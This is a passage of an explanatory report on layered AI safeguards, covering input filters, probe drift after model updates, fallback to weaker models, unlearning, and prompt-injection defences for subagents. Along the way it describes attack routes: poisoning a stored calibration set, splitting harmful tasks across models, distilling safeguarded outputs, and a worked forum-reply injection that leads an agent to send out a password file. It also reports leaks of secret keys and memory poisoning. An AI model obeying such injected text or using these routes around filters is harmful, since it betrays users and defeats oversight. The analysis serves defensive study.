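InjecGuard and GradSafe have nearly opposite blind spots, so blocking whatever either one flags would stop far more attacks than using either alone. PromptGuard's perfect record is worthless because it also flagged every harmless request. Without PromptGuard, the finding depends heavily on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that took about 260 times as long per check as LlamaGuard and cost about a cent per check. A filter this slow and expensive belongs in the second stage of a cascade, where it would check only what a cheaper filter passed on.

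A developer who wanted the benefit of "at least one filter" would have to run several and block whatever any of them flagged. The five filters other than PromptGuard would together flag between 14% and 43% of the harmless requests, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. The rate would be much lower in ordinary traffic, because these requests were unusually hard to classify. One, for example, asked for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved.

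The ten techniques were also mostly designed to fool a model, not a filter. In a smaller test, Xin and colleagues changed one attack so that it kept going until the answer also passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter, while the average number of rounds rose only from 2.03 to 3.42. They conclude that filters meaningfully increase the effort needed for jailbreaking, but an extra round or two is little work for an automated attack. The test involved only one filter and a small model, so a stronger pipeline might block more attacks.

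### When the model changes

A text filter can stay in place when the developer updates the protected model, because the filter still reads the same kind of text. A probe reads the model's internal signals, and an update can change what those signals mean.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, changed the models and tested the same probes again. Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely had little effect on the probes' accuracy. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, caused a large drop in accuracy in 43% to 54% of cases. Large drops were most common for probes that detect private information, occurring in 57% of all cases, compared with 36% for probes that detect harmful requests.

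Duan mainly measured how well a probe ranks prompts, that is, how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one. But a filter blocks prompts that score above a fixed threshold, and an update can move all the scores without changing their order. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and 1% are above the threshold. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the filter will block about 15% of harmless prompts, even though the probe ranks prompts as well as before.

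In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found shifts of this size in practice. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated one without changing the probe or threshold. In 10 of 18 cases, the false positive rate at least doubled. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the ranking score barely changed. Duan's criteria would have passed all 18 probes.

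Those ten probes caught more harmful prompts than before, but they also wrongly flagged more honest users. The update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct was the dangerous case, because it cut the share of harmful prompts the probe caught from 73.8% to 36.5%. If that probe were the first stage of a cascade, no second filter could lift the total above 36.5%. The company might not notice the problem, because a first stage that flags too little lowers the computing bill, whereas flagging too much would raise it.

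Only one of the 18 cases went this way, so the study can't show how common it is. Eight of the ten cases with more false positives were in one group of nine, most of which involved turning a raw model into a chat assistant, probably a bigger change than most product updates. The other nine cases were updates between chat models or steps in their training, and six of them stayed within a factor of two. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters. Developers can avoid most of the problem by training a new probe for each version of a model.

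The easiest repair is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and set the threshold again. This brought the false positive rate back to about 1% in all nine cases Shire and Kim tested. It doesn't necessarily restore the share of harmful prompts caught, which in one case was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the repair.

The repair also depends on keeping the stored prompts away from attackers. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, at most ten prompts can score above the threshold. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the prompts with harmful ones that scored very high, those ten used up the allowance, so the new threshold was higher than every harmless prompt's score. The probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. The developer could detect this failure by testing the probe on a separate, secret set of harmful prompts before putting the new threshold into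 use.

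## Replacing a strong model with a weaker one

When a filter flags a request, falling back to a weaker model gives honest users more help than a refusal would. A developer can also weaken a model in training by holding back a skill or removing the knowledge behind it. Both protections depend on attackers not being able to get the missing ability elsewhere.

### How Claude Fable 5 hands over a request

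Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that anyone can use Fable 5, but only vetted partners get Mythos 5, which has some safeguards switched off. At launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. Two days later, it replaced a hidden limit on requests about frontier AI development with the same kind of fallback.

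In Anthropic's apps, a notice shows which model answered, and the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. Developers who use the API get a refusal unless they opt in to fallback.

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback to a weaker model. That average is a poor guide to any particular profession, because Fable 5 initially handed over almost every biology question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% in testing after the biology filter was retrained. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms and lab results, but it still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

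The fallback model also changed for biology requests, which now go to the newer Opus 5. Hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the fallbacks that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have of their own. The table shows where flagged requests go.

| Model the user chose | Offensive hacking | Dual-use biology | Frontier AI development | Distillation |
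|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to the most dangerous discoveries, so Opus 5 can be the safe substitute in biology. But it is better at hacking than Opus 4.8, so it can still need to be replaced for hacking tasks.

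Fable 5.2, released in November, is again the public version of a Mythos model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes its safeguards for cybersecurity and biology as strong. Fable 5.2 probably uses fallback too, but Anthropic's guide to model switching lists only Fable 5 and 5.1.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some conversations with people in acute distress to a stronger reasoning model. In February 2026, it began sending some suspected hacking requests from its programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to the less capable GPT-5.2. With Astra, OpenAI has emphasised refusals, closer monitoring and restricted access.

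The fallback to a weaker model can come late in a task. Anthropic ran Fable 5's hacking filter on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get towards a working attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine. The filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the stronger model had already done some work. Anthropic reports that the safeguards kept Fable 5 from making any progress in its launch tests, which suggests those turns were mostly preparation, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade the filter.

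Fallback also gives attackers a way to harm other users. The filters check everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so a stranger's text can move someone's conversation to the weaker model. An attacker might do this on purpose if the weaker model were easier to hijack. This is like a downgrade attack in network security, in which an attacker forces a connection onto an older, less secure protocol. The danger is probably small for now, because Anthropic found Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 broadly comparable at resisting malicious attacks when working as agents.

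### What the fallback model can't do

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. That is true as long as the filter catches the request. Someone who gets past the filter can use the underlying model, whose abilities Anthropic measured by testing Mythos 5 with its safeguards off.

| Test | What it measures | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
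|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Finding a way to crash fully patched software | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
| ExploitBench | Steps completed towards a working attack | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Building a complete working attack | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is 5.7 percentage points on the first test and 79.6 on the last. Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing a known flaw, but much worse at turning a flaw into a complete attack. In the Firefox test, it often gained partial control of the program but failed to finish the attack.

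These scores show which part of an attacker's work the fallback makes harder, but they don't directly measure whether a real attack would succeed. The Firefox test, for example, left out the sandbox that normally limits the damage when someone takes over part of the browser.

### When a fallback is safe enough

Let S, F and A be the dangerous capabilities of the strong model, the fallback model and the best freely available tool, all measured on the same scale. F should include only what an attacker can get from the fallback with its own safeguards in place.

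If the company refuses a request, the attacker can still use the free tool (A). If the company instead falls back to a weaker model (F), the attacker can use the better of the two, max(F, A), so the fallback adds max(0, F − A) compared with a refusal. Bypassing the filter gives the attacker the strong model (S), which adds S − max(F, A) compared with the fallback.

The two gains add up to S − A as long as the strong model is the best of the three. A stronger fallback therefore makes a bypass less valuable, but only by giving everyone without a bypass the same amount of additional capability.

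On ExploitBench, S is 78 and F is 40. GPT-5.5 scored 34 with its safeguards off, so that score is a rough stand-in for A, although the public version has safeguards. The table shows how the result changes with other values of A.

| Best free tool (A) | Gain from the fallback alone | Further gain from a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 38 |
| 34 | 6 | 38 |
| 50 | 0 | 28 |
| 75 | 0 | 3 |

When A is 20, the fallback helps the attacker a lot, and a refusal would be safer. When A is 50, the fallback gives the attacker nothing new, so the developer might as well use it instead of refusing honest users. When A is 75, even a perfect filter withholds only three points, and the developer should ask whether that justifies diverting all those harmless requests. A fallback that helps attackers too much one year may therefore be harmless the next, even if the fallback doesn't change.

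The attacker's gain also depends on the quality of the filter. Suppose the attacker has a 10% chance of getting past it. With A at 20, a system that refuses flagged requests gives the attacker an expected gain of 0.1 × 58, or 5.8 points. A system with a fallback gives 20 + 0.1 × 38, or 23.8. The attacker can get 20 of those points from the fallback without a jailbreak, so further work on the filter would do little to reduce the total.

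Anyone can already choose Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's apps, so routing a request there gives an attacker nothing new, provided the model has the same safeguards either way. In that case, F − A measures the risk of offering Opus 4.8 to the public. It measures the risk of the fallback itself if the fallback model isn't otherwise available, or if the company relaxes that model's safeguards for requests that another filter has already checked.

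Anthropic made a similar comparison in June, after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration attack the researchers had obtained. For that task S, F and A were about equal, so an attacker gained nothing from the bypass. The comparison is much weaker evidence of what else the same technique might have unlocked.

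Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks partly by "capability gain", meaning how far they take a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. This is close to S − max(F, A). The proposal also scores how many tasks a jailbreak works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find, none of which the subtraction measures.

The hardest part is choosing the scale. The same two models are 5.7 points apart on CyberGym and 79.6 apart on another hacking test, so a developer who used only CyberGym would conclude that a bypass hardly matters. Doing the calculation for each step of an attack is safer. In biology, Anthropic relies heavily on experts' judgments of how much a model would help a weapons project, which are harder to subtract. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the biology fallback, it justified the choice by comparing Opus 5 with Fable 5. That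 comparison addresses S − F, but the criterion also requires a comparison with what anyone can get for free.

The gap may not close as free tools improve, because developers keep releasing stronger models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its hacking tests. A company that upgrades the strong model and the fallback at different times has to repeat the calculation after each upgrade.

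### Holding back a skill in training

Falling back to a weaker model leaves the dangerous skill in the strong model's weights. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, well-funded state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biology skills without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Filters would not help after such a theft, but a limit trained into the model would remain, at least until the thief trained the model further.

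Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. It had just given a small group of partners access to Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic reports that while training Opus 4.7 it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking skills, that is, to reduce them without reducing its other abilities.

Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, compared with 73.8% for Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. gentic.news calls the flat result a policy choice rather than a limit on what the model could have learned. This is plausible, because Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 in many other areas, including programming, which is closely related to hacking.

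The scores are weak evidence, however. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so a difference of 0.7 points is about 11 tasks. If each model tries every task once, chance alone would often produce a difference of one or two points. Opus 4.7 also fell from 83.7% to 79.3% on BrowseComp, a web search test, although Anthropic announced no effort to weaken that ability. The ten-point gap to Mythos Preview doesn't measure the intervention's effect either, because Mythos Preview was more capable in general.

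To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the attempt to reduce hacking skill. If there was a reduction, it didn't last long in the product line, since Opus 4.8, released at the end of May, scored 78.1%.

A gentler approach is to leave out the training that would most improve a dangerous skill. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as a general-purpose model without specific training for hacking, and attributes its hacking skill mostly to general improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model had almost as many partial successes as Mythos 5 in the Firefox test, but that its rate of full success was only about halfway between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Leaving out specialised training may therefore have limited the model much more at the last step of an attack than at the earlier ones. The models also differ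 in other ways, so this pattern can't be attributed entirely to training.

Withholding a skill from a model also withholds it from defenders. Anthropic invited security professionals to apply for fewer restrictions on Opus 4.7, but switching off a filter can't restore a skill that the model never learned. The Fable and Mythos arrangement avoids this problem by keeping one highly skilled model and varying who can use all of it, but it depends on the filter working.

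### Removing knowledge

A developer can also try to remove specific knowledge, such as how to grow a dangerous virus. One method is unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject. Another is to filter material on the subject out of the training data.

Unlearning has often hidden knowledge instead of removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, simulated an attacker who knew some of the facts that a model was supposed to have lost. They retrained the model on those facts, then tested it on other unlearned facts that it couldn't have worked out from the first set. The model regained 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning, which it could only have done using information still in its weights.

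Filtering the data does much better on this kind of test. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, which a small classifier then reviewed. The models trained on filtered data knew far less about the dangerous subjects than those trained on unfiltered data, and did as well on unrelated ones.

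O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant throughout. Earlier safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge, which takes a lot of suitable text and computing.

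But the missing knowledge mattered much less when O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant text in the prompt, as a search tool might, because the models could read the facts and use them. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped against this. No defence they tested held when the attacker retrained the model and then supplied the facts.

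The less encouraging result is more relevant to a fallback model on a company's own servers, because users can't retrain Opus 4.8 but can paste documents into a conversation. Filtering its training data would protect such a model best against requests for facts that are hard to find. If the facts are in a textbook, an attacker can already get them without the model, and would use the model to interpret and apply them.

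Filtering may also work less well on larger models. *Deep Ignorance* tested small models, using questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A more capable model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or work out missing facts from ordinary science.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tried to solve the problem of documents that filters miss. Their method steers what the model learns about a subject into a reserved set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. When some documents were mislabeled, the method was better than filtering at removing the unwanted subject while keeping other knowledge. Retraining the model to recover the deleted knowledge took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. They too used small models, and they removed general biology learned from Wikipedia, so it isn't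 yet clear how well the method would separate dangerous biology from medicine.

### Taking the missing step elsewhere

All three ways of weakening a model leave a gap that attackers can learn about. If they know that Opus 4.8 finds flaws well but rarely completes an attack, they can use it to find flaws and have another model, a specialised program or a human expert complete the attack, without having to fool the filter on Fable 5. When a developer removes one skill more precisely, attackers can see more clearly what they need to replace.

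In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested an attack that splits a task between two models. The attacker gives the difficult but innocent parts to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weak model that doesn't. In one experiment, they combined Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B to produce code with deliberate security flaws. The combination succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than 3%. Both models are now old, but the experiment didn't depend on a defect that a later version could repair, because each model did what its developer had allowed.

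This is a problem for the criterion based on S, F and A, because max(F, A) assumes that the attacker uses only one tool. Suppose an attack requires finding a flaw and then exploiting it. The fallback finds the flaw 80% of the time and can exploit it 10% of the time, so it succeeds 8% of the time overall. A free tool finds the flaw 10% of the time and can exploit it 60% of the time, so it succeeds 6% of the time. Under the formula, the fallback adds two percentage points to the attacker's success rate. But an attacker who uses the fallback for the first step and the free tool for the second succeeds 48% of the time, 42 points more than with the free tool alone.

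A developer should therefore replace max(F, A) with the best result an attacker could get by combining the two. This makes the fallback look more dangerous and a bypass look less valuable. Testing the fallback by itself can't establish that it is safe, because its safety depends on what other tools do well.

Later research looked for ways to detect such attacks. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2025) split harmful tasks into harmless-looking requests and found that GPT-4o completed them 87% of the time on average. A small monitor that checked the requests as they accumulated stopped up to 93% of the attacks. That is a strong result for a cheap defence, but the monitor had access to every request, and no company has that when an attacker sends some of them elsewhere.

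Companies can at least look for the attack steps that reach them. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests.

An attacker can also use the strong model to improve the free tools, which in terms of the criterion means using S to raise A. Kaunismaa and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, collected a protected model's answers to harmless questions in subjects close to dangerous chemistry, then trained an open model on them. This closed about 40% of the gap in dangerous chemistry between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. No single answer was harmful, so the filters had nothing to block.

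The attack worked better when the answers came from a more capable model. That is an argument for a fallback that also covers harmless questions near a dangerous subject, as Fable 5's did for most of chemistry at launch. The attacker would then be training on the weaker model's answers, but honest chemists would get those weaker answers too.

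## Weak subagents that read untrusted material

Developers use weaker models as fallbacks for requests that look dangerous, but also give them work that looks safe, such as reading web pages, summarising email and sorting documents. The adversary in these tasks is usually whoever wrote the material, and the user may never look at the original.

### Why small models do the reading

Reading takes a lot of computing and seems to need little skill. To answer one question about a software bug, an agent might read 20 web pages of 10,000 tokens each and use only two paragraphs of them. If a subagent costs a tenth as much per token as the main model, having it read the pages instead cuts the reading cost by about 90%. The main model also has less irrelevant text to work through.

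Model developers encourage this division of labour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) recommends the small model for summaries, classification and browser use, and as a subagent for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on coding work. Haiku 5.5 costs about 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5, so developers have more reason to use it for reading.

### From page to summary to action

For example, a laboratory technician's inventory program keeps crashing, and a stranger has replied in the forum thread about the bug. In a part of the reply aimed at AI systems, the stranger claims that the repair requires sending the program's settings file to an outside address.

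Suppose a main model has a weak subagent read a thread about a problem and report the fix. An attacker has posted a reply that lists sending the settings file as one of the steps. The subagent treats the reply as genuine advice and includes the step in its summary. The main model receives only the summary, where the attacker's instruction is one item in a list of advice from another part of the same system. The main model can open files and send messages, so it sends the settings file, which contains a database password.

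The subagent didn't need permission to send anything. Its summary of the thread also left out clues that the main model could have used, such as the odd wording and the fact that only one new account recommended the step. Filters that receive only part of an exchange can miss clues in the same way.

A careful main model might check the advice before acting on it, but some evidence suggests that current models don't always do so. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of Opus 5's system card (the safety report published with the model) against the company's internal records. Mythos 5 found reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to study subagents in future assessments. The finding concerns ordinary use, but the same behavior would help an attacker.

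The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, either. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises those inboxes.

### Judgement and authority

Limiting the authority of a subagent that reads untrusted material reduces what an attacker can do after fooling it, but weakening its judgement makes it easier to fool.

Suppose a hostile page fools a strong reader once in 500 attempts and a weak one once in 50. Each success costs the user $100 if the reader has narrow authority and $50,000 if it has wide authority. The table gives the average loss per hostile page.

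| | Narrow authority | Wide authority |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judgement | $0.20 | $100 |
| Weak judgement | $2 | $1,000 |

A weak reader with wide authority is the worst combination because the attacker succeeds more often and gains more from each success. In this example, switching to a strong reader would cut the average loss from $1,000 to $100, while narrowing the weak reader's authority would cut it to $2.

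With other numbers the stronger reader could be the better choice, but repeated attempts favour limiting what the subagent can do. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about an 86% chance of fooling even the strong reader at least once, but those attempts can't make a subagent send a message if it has no way to send one.

Most main agents combine strong judgement with wide authority because they have to carry out tasks. A strong reader with narrow authority is the safest of the four combinations, but it is expensive for bulk reading. A weak reader with narrow authority is a reasonable substitute as long as no component with wide authority acts on its output unchecked. In the forum example, the subagent could only read, but the main model acted on its summary, so the attacker effectively gained the main model's authority.

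Permissions can also be wider than they look. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses 11 real attacks on AI agents. In one, hidden text in a code file got Claude Code to read secret keys and leak them through a network command it could run without the user's approval. Another exploited ChatGPT's seemingly minor permission to save notes to its long-term memory. A document planted instructions there, and the app then kept sending the user's later conversations to the attacker.

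The paper classes all 11 attacks as failures to control where information goes, and at least six as cases where the agent had more permissions than it needed. The attacks targeted whole agents rather than subagents, but a developer who gives a subagent the main agent's permissions exposes the user to the same attacks through a weaker model.

### Whether smaller models are easier to fool

Among OpenAI's models, the smaller ones seem to fall for prompt injection more often, as one would expect. Anthropic reports results on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that had worked on a range of models, which Gray Swan built with British and American government testers and several AI developers. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of that model, 30.4% against the Terra version, and 43.9% against Luna.

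Anthropic's models don't follow this pattern. The table gives their results on the same benchmark and on three tests with attackers who adapt. The coding test allowed 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, the computer-use test 200 in each of 14, and the browser test 10 in each of 129. All figures are for models that reason before answering and have no extra safeguards.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | Coding, success per attempt | Computer use, success per attempt | Browser use, success per attempt |
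|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

In the system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes its recent Opus and Mythos models as more capable than Sonnet 5. Yet Sonnet 5 resisted attacks best of the four models in the coding and browser tests, though it did worst on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the browser test, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 32 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5. The difference between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 is less certain, because attacks succeeded in 9 of the 129 browser environments for Sonnet 5 and 11 for Opus 5.

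Size alone can't explain these results. Opus 5's rate in the browser test is about an eighth of Opus 4.8's, although both are in the same product tier. The Mythos line got worse, with a rate of 29.7% for Mythos 5, up from the 5.9% VentureBeat gives for the earlier Mythos Preview on what appears to be the same test.

Training probably causes much of the variation. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, thinks that training models to resist these attacks has made the attacks much harder to carry out. But Anthropic's system card doesn't give the models' sizes, and the models also differ in training, so the figures can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

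The task can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in a coding test, but on a graphical interface the attacker had a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries.

The newer Haiku 5.5 also resists attacks unevenly. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that it largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. A developer choosing a model to read web pages should therefore compare results for that task rather than assume that the larger model is safer.

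### Which part stopped the attack

Anthropic also ran the browser test with "auto mode", which adds probes that check incoming material and a classifier that checks outgoing actions. No attack succeeded against Opus 5, a result that The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called a big deal. The result is only partly due to the model, because auto mode also cut the success rate of attacks on Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero. A developer who used Mythos 5 without those safeguards would have only the model's own resistance to rely on.

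In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model plans, others read tool results and stored notes, and another writes the answer. They hid instructions in the tool results and notes, then recorded what stopped each attack. The table shows the results for 90 attacks per model, before they added any defence of their own.

| Model | Stopped by the cloud provider's filter | Handled by the model | Successful attacks |
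|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 84 | 6 |

Four of the models have an attack success rate of zero, but Azure's filter helped GPT-5 in 54 of the 90 cases. Hossain and colleagues call this "borrowed safety", because the application's developer doesn't control it and could lose it by changing the model or provider. The benchmark that Anthropic reports has the same ambiguity, because it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include filters.

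Azure's filter acted first on those 54 attacks, so nobody knows whether GPT-5 would have fallen for them. To find out, a developer has to repeat the test without the filter, which Hossain and colleagues recommend doing where possible.

Their own defence compares each sentence with a list of 20 attack phrases whenever text passes from one part of the system to another. It blocked all 30 attacks hidden in tool results on each of the five models. The attacks' success rate on Llama was already zero, so the defence didn't change it, but it moved the protection from the model to software that the developer controls.

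The phrase list also has a blind spot for reworded instructions. When the attacker paraphrased them, attacks succeeded 57% to 67% of the time on the three models tested, about as often as with no defence. Each figure comes from only 30 examples, so small differences between models mean little, but the weakness appeared on all three.

### Designs that assume the reader will be fooled

Willison advises against using AI systems where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, even though 6,000 attacks on one system failed. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Designers can instead assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the subagent reading it, and limit the consequences.

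Willison described one such design in 2023, the "dual LLM" pattern. A planning model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model without tools. Ordinary software carries the quarantined model's output from step to step without showing it to the planning model.

Suppose the technician asks the assistant to find a fix in the forum thread and email it to a colleague. The planner sets out the steps before either model opens the thread. The quarantined model then reads the thread, and the software puts its answer straight into the email. A hostile reply in the thread can corrupt the text of the email, but it can't add a step or change the recipient.

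A developer can restrict the reader further by limiting the form of its output. A subagent that sorts email into five folders can be allowed to return only a number from 1 to 5. An attacker can still get a message put in the wrong folder, but cannot use that number to pass an instruction to the next model. Summaries are much riskier because they can contain any sentence.

The two-model pattern is weaker when the plan needs a detail from the untrusted text. If the technician asks the assistant to send the program's error log to whoever posted the fix, the address has to come from the thread, where an attacker may have planted a different one.

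CaMeL, a system from 2025, deals with this by tracking where information comes from. Its planning model writes the task as a short program, and an interpreter runs the program and records the source of each value. Before every action, the interpreter checks those sources against a security policy, which might forbid sending a private file to an address from a public forum. Even if the attacker fools the reader, the interpreter still has a record of where the address came from.

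Many agents choose each tool after seeing what the last one returned, rather than planning the whole task in advance. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for these agents that authority can only shrink along a chain of tools. Its software sits between the agent and its tools and gives every piece of data a "budget" that lists where the data may still go.

When a tool combines several inputs, the software calculates the budget of the result as

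B(result) = Pass(tool) ∩ B(input 1) ∩ B(input 2) ∩ …

Pass(tool) is the largest set of permissions that the tool allows for its output, and ∩ keeps only the permissions that appear in every set. Suppose an agent summarises a salary spreadsheet together with some public news. The salaries may only be shown on the user's screen, while the news may also be emailed. The summary can be shown on the screen but not emailed, because the salaries can't be emailed.

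Under the same rule, if a hostile page's budget doesn't allow its text to trigger an outgoing message, neither does the budget of any summary based on it, however persuasive the summary is. The software assumes that anything in the model's context may have influenced what the model writes next, so the reader can't remove the text's limits by rephrasing it.

Many older systems give data a single label, such as "secret", which is a clumsy way to express which destinations are allowed. Ten destinations have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and each would need its own label, whereas a budget can record any of them with ten yes-or-no entries.

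Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones with five models. Attacks succeeded 25% to 68% of the time without ChainCaps and 0% to 4.8% of the time with it. Agents using it still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks.

Jiang and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks through ChainCaps and through versions of two earlier designs, Fides, which labels data, and PFI, which isolates tool calls from each other. On recordings from GPT-5.1, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of attack traces, compared with 16.1% for the Fides version and 10.1% for the PFI version. The researchers caution that they modelled only the central rule of each earlier design. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much each kind of rule can express than of which product is safest.

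The 59.5% may also understate how well ChainCaps works, because many of the recorded traces seem to have contained no harmful step to block. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChainCaps blocked only 24.4% of traces, but undefended attacks on that model succeeded only about 25% of the time. The two rates were also close for Opus 4.6 (31.0% and 31.5%), though further apart for Sonnet 4 (58.9% and 67.8%).

ChainCaps works only as well as its descriptions of what each tool does and where each kind of data may go. In a separate test, it blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions. With naive descriptions, it blocked only 27.3%, and the agents completed only half of the harmless tasks. An attacker could therefore look for carelessly described tools. Some attacks also succeeded by writing a script that ran later, outside the software's control.

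The software blocked all 14 attacks in a test where the attackers adapted to it. With so few attempts, the attackers' true success rate could still be as high as about 19%.

### What the limits cost and what they let through

These limits can make agents less useful. An agent often has to follow instructions it finds while working, such as those in a software manual, and it is hard to write a strict rule that separates a manual from an attack. Information tracking can also become too restrictive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that when a model reads several sources, the system has to assume that all of them influenced the answer, so after enough steps every piece of data carries every restriction.

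Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem when ChainCaps had a false positive rate of 45% on a set of difficult but harmless tasks. Clearing the accumulated restrictions between tasks reduced the rate to 20%, which would still frustrate people doing similar work.

Developers can let more legitimate actions through by allowing specific exceptions. ChainCaps accepts a signed, single-use permission for one action, so a manager could approve sending one salary summary without allowing all future ones. A system could also give the agent more freedom to follow instructions from a verified source, such as a software company's signed manual. The agent should still have limits when following the manual, because a signature proves who wrote it but doesn't guarantee that its contents are safe.

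The other part of the objection is harder to answer because all these designs control where information goes, but none checks whether it is true. In the two-model pattern, a hostile forum reply can still put a bad fix in the colleague's email. The paper acknowledges that false data can affect what an agent does even when the agent follows no outside instructions.

In many tasks, that is still a large improvement, because a bad fix does much less harm than a stolen password. But sometimes false content is enough for an attack to succeed. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, a criminal can divert the payment by getting a different account number into the summary.

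Tracking where data came from can help with the invoice, even though the system can't tell which account number is correct. The system can record that the number came from an email and require confirmation before paying an account the user hasn't paid before. The user then has to check the number somewhere other than the email. People approve requests they don't understand, especially when they get many, so developers should reserve confirmations for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments.

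## Setting how much a filter blocks

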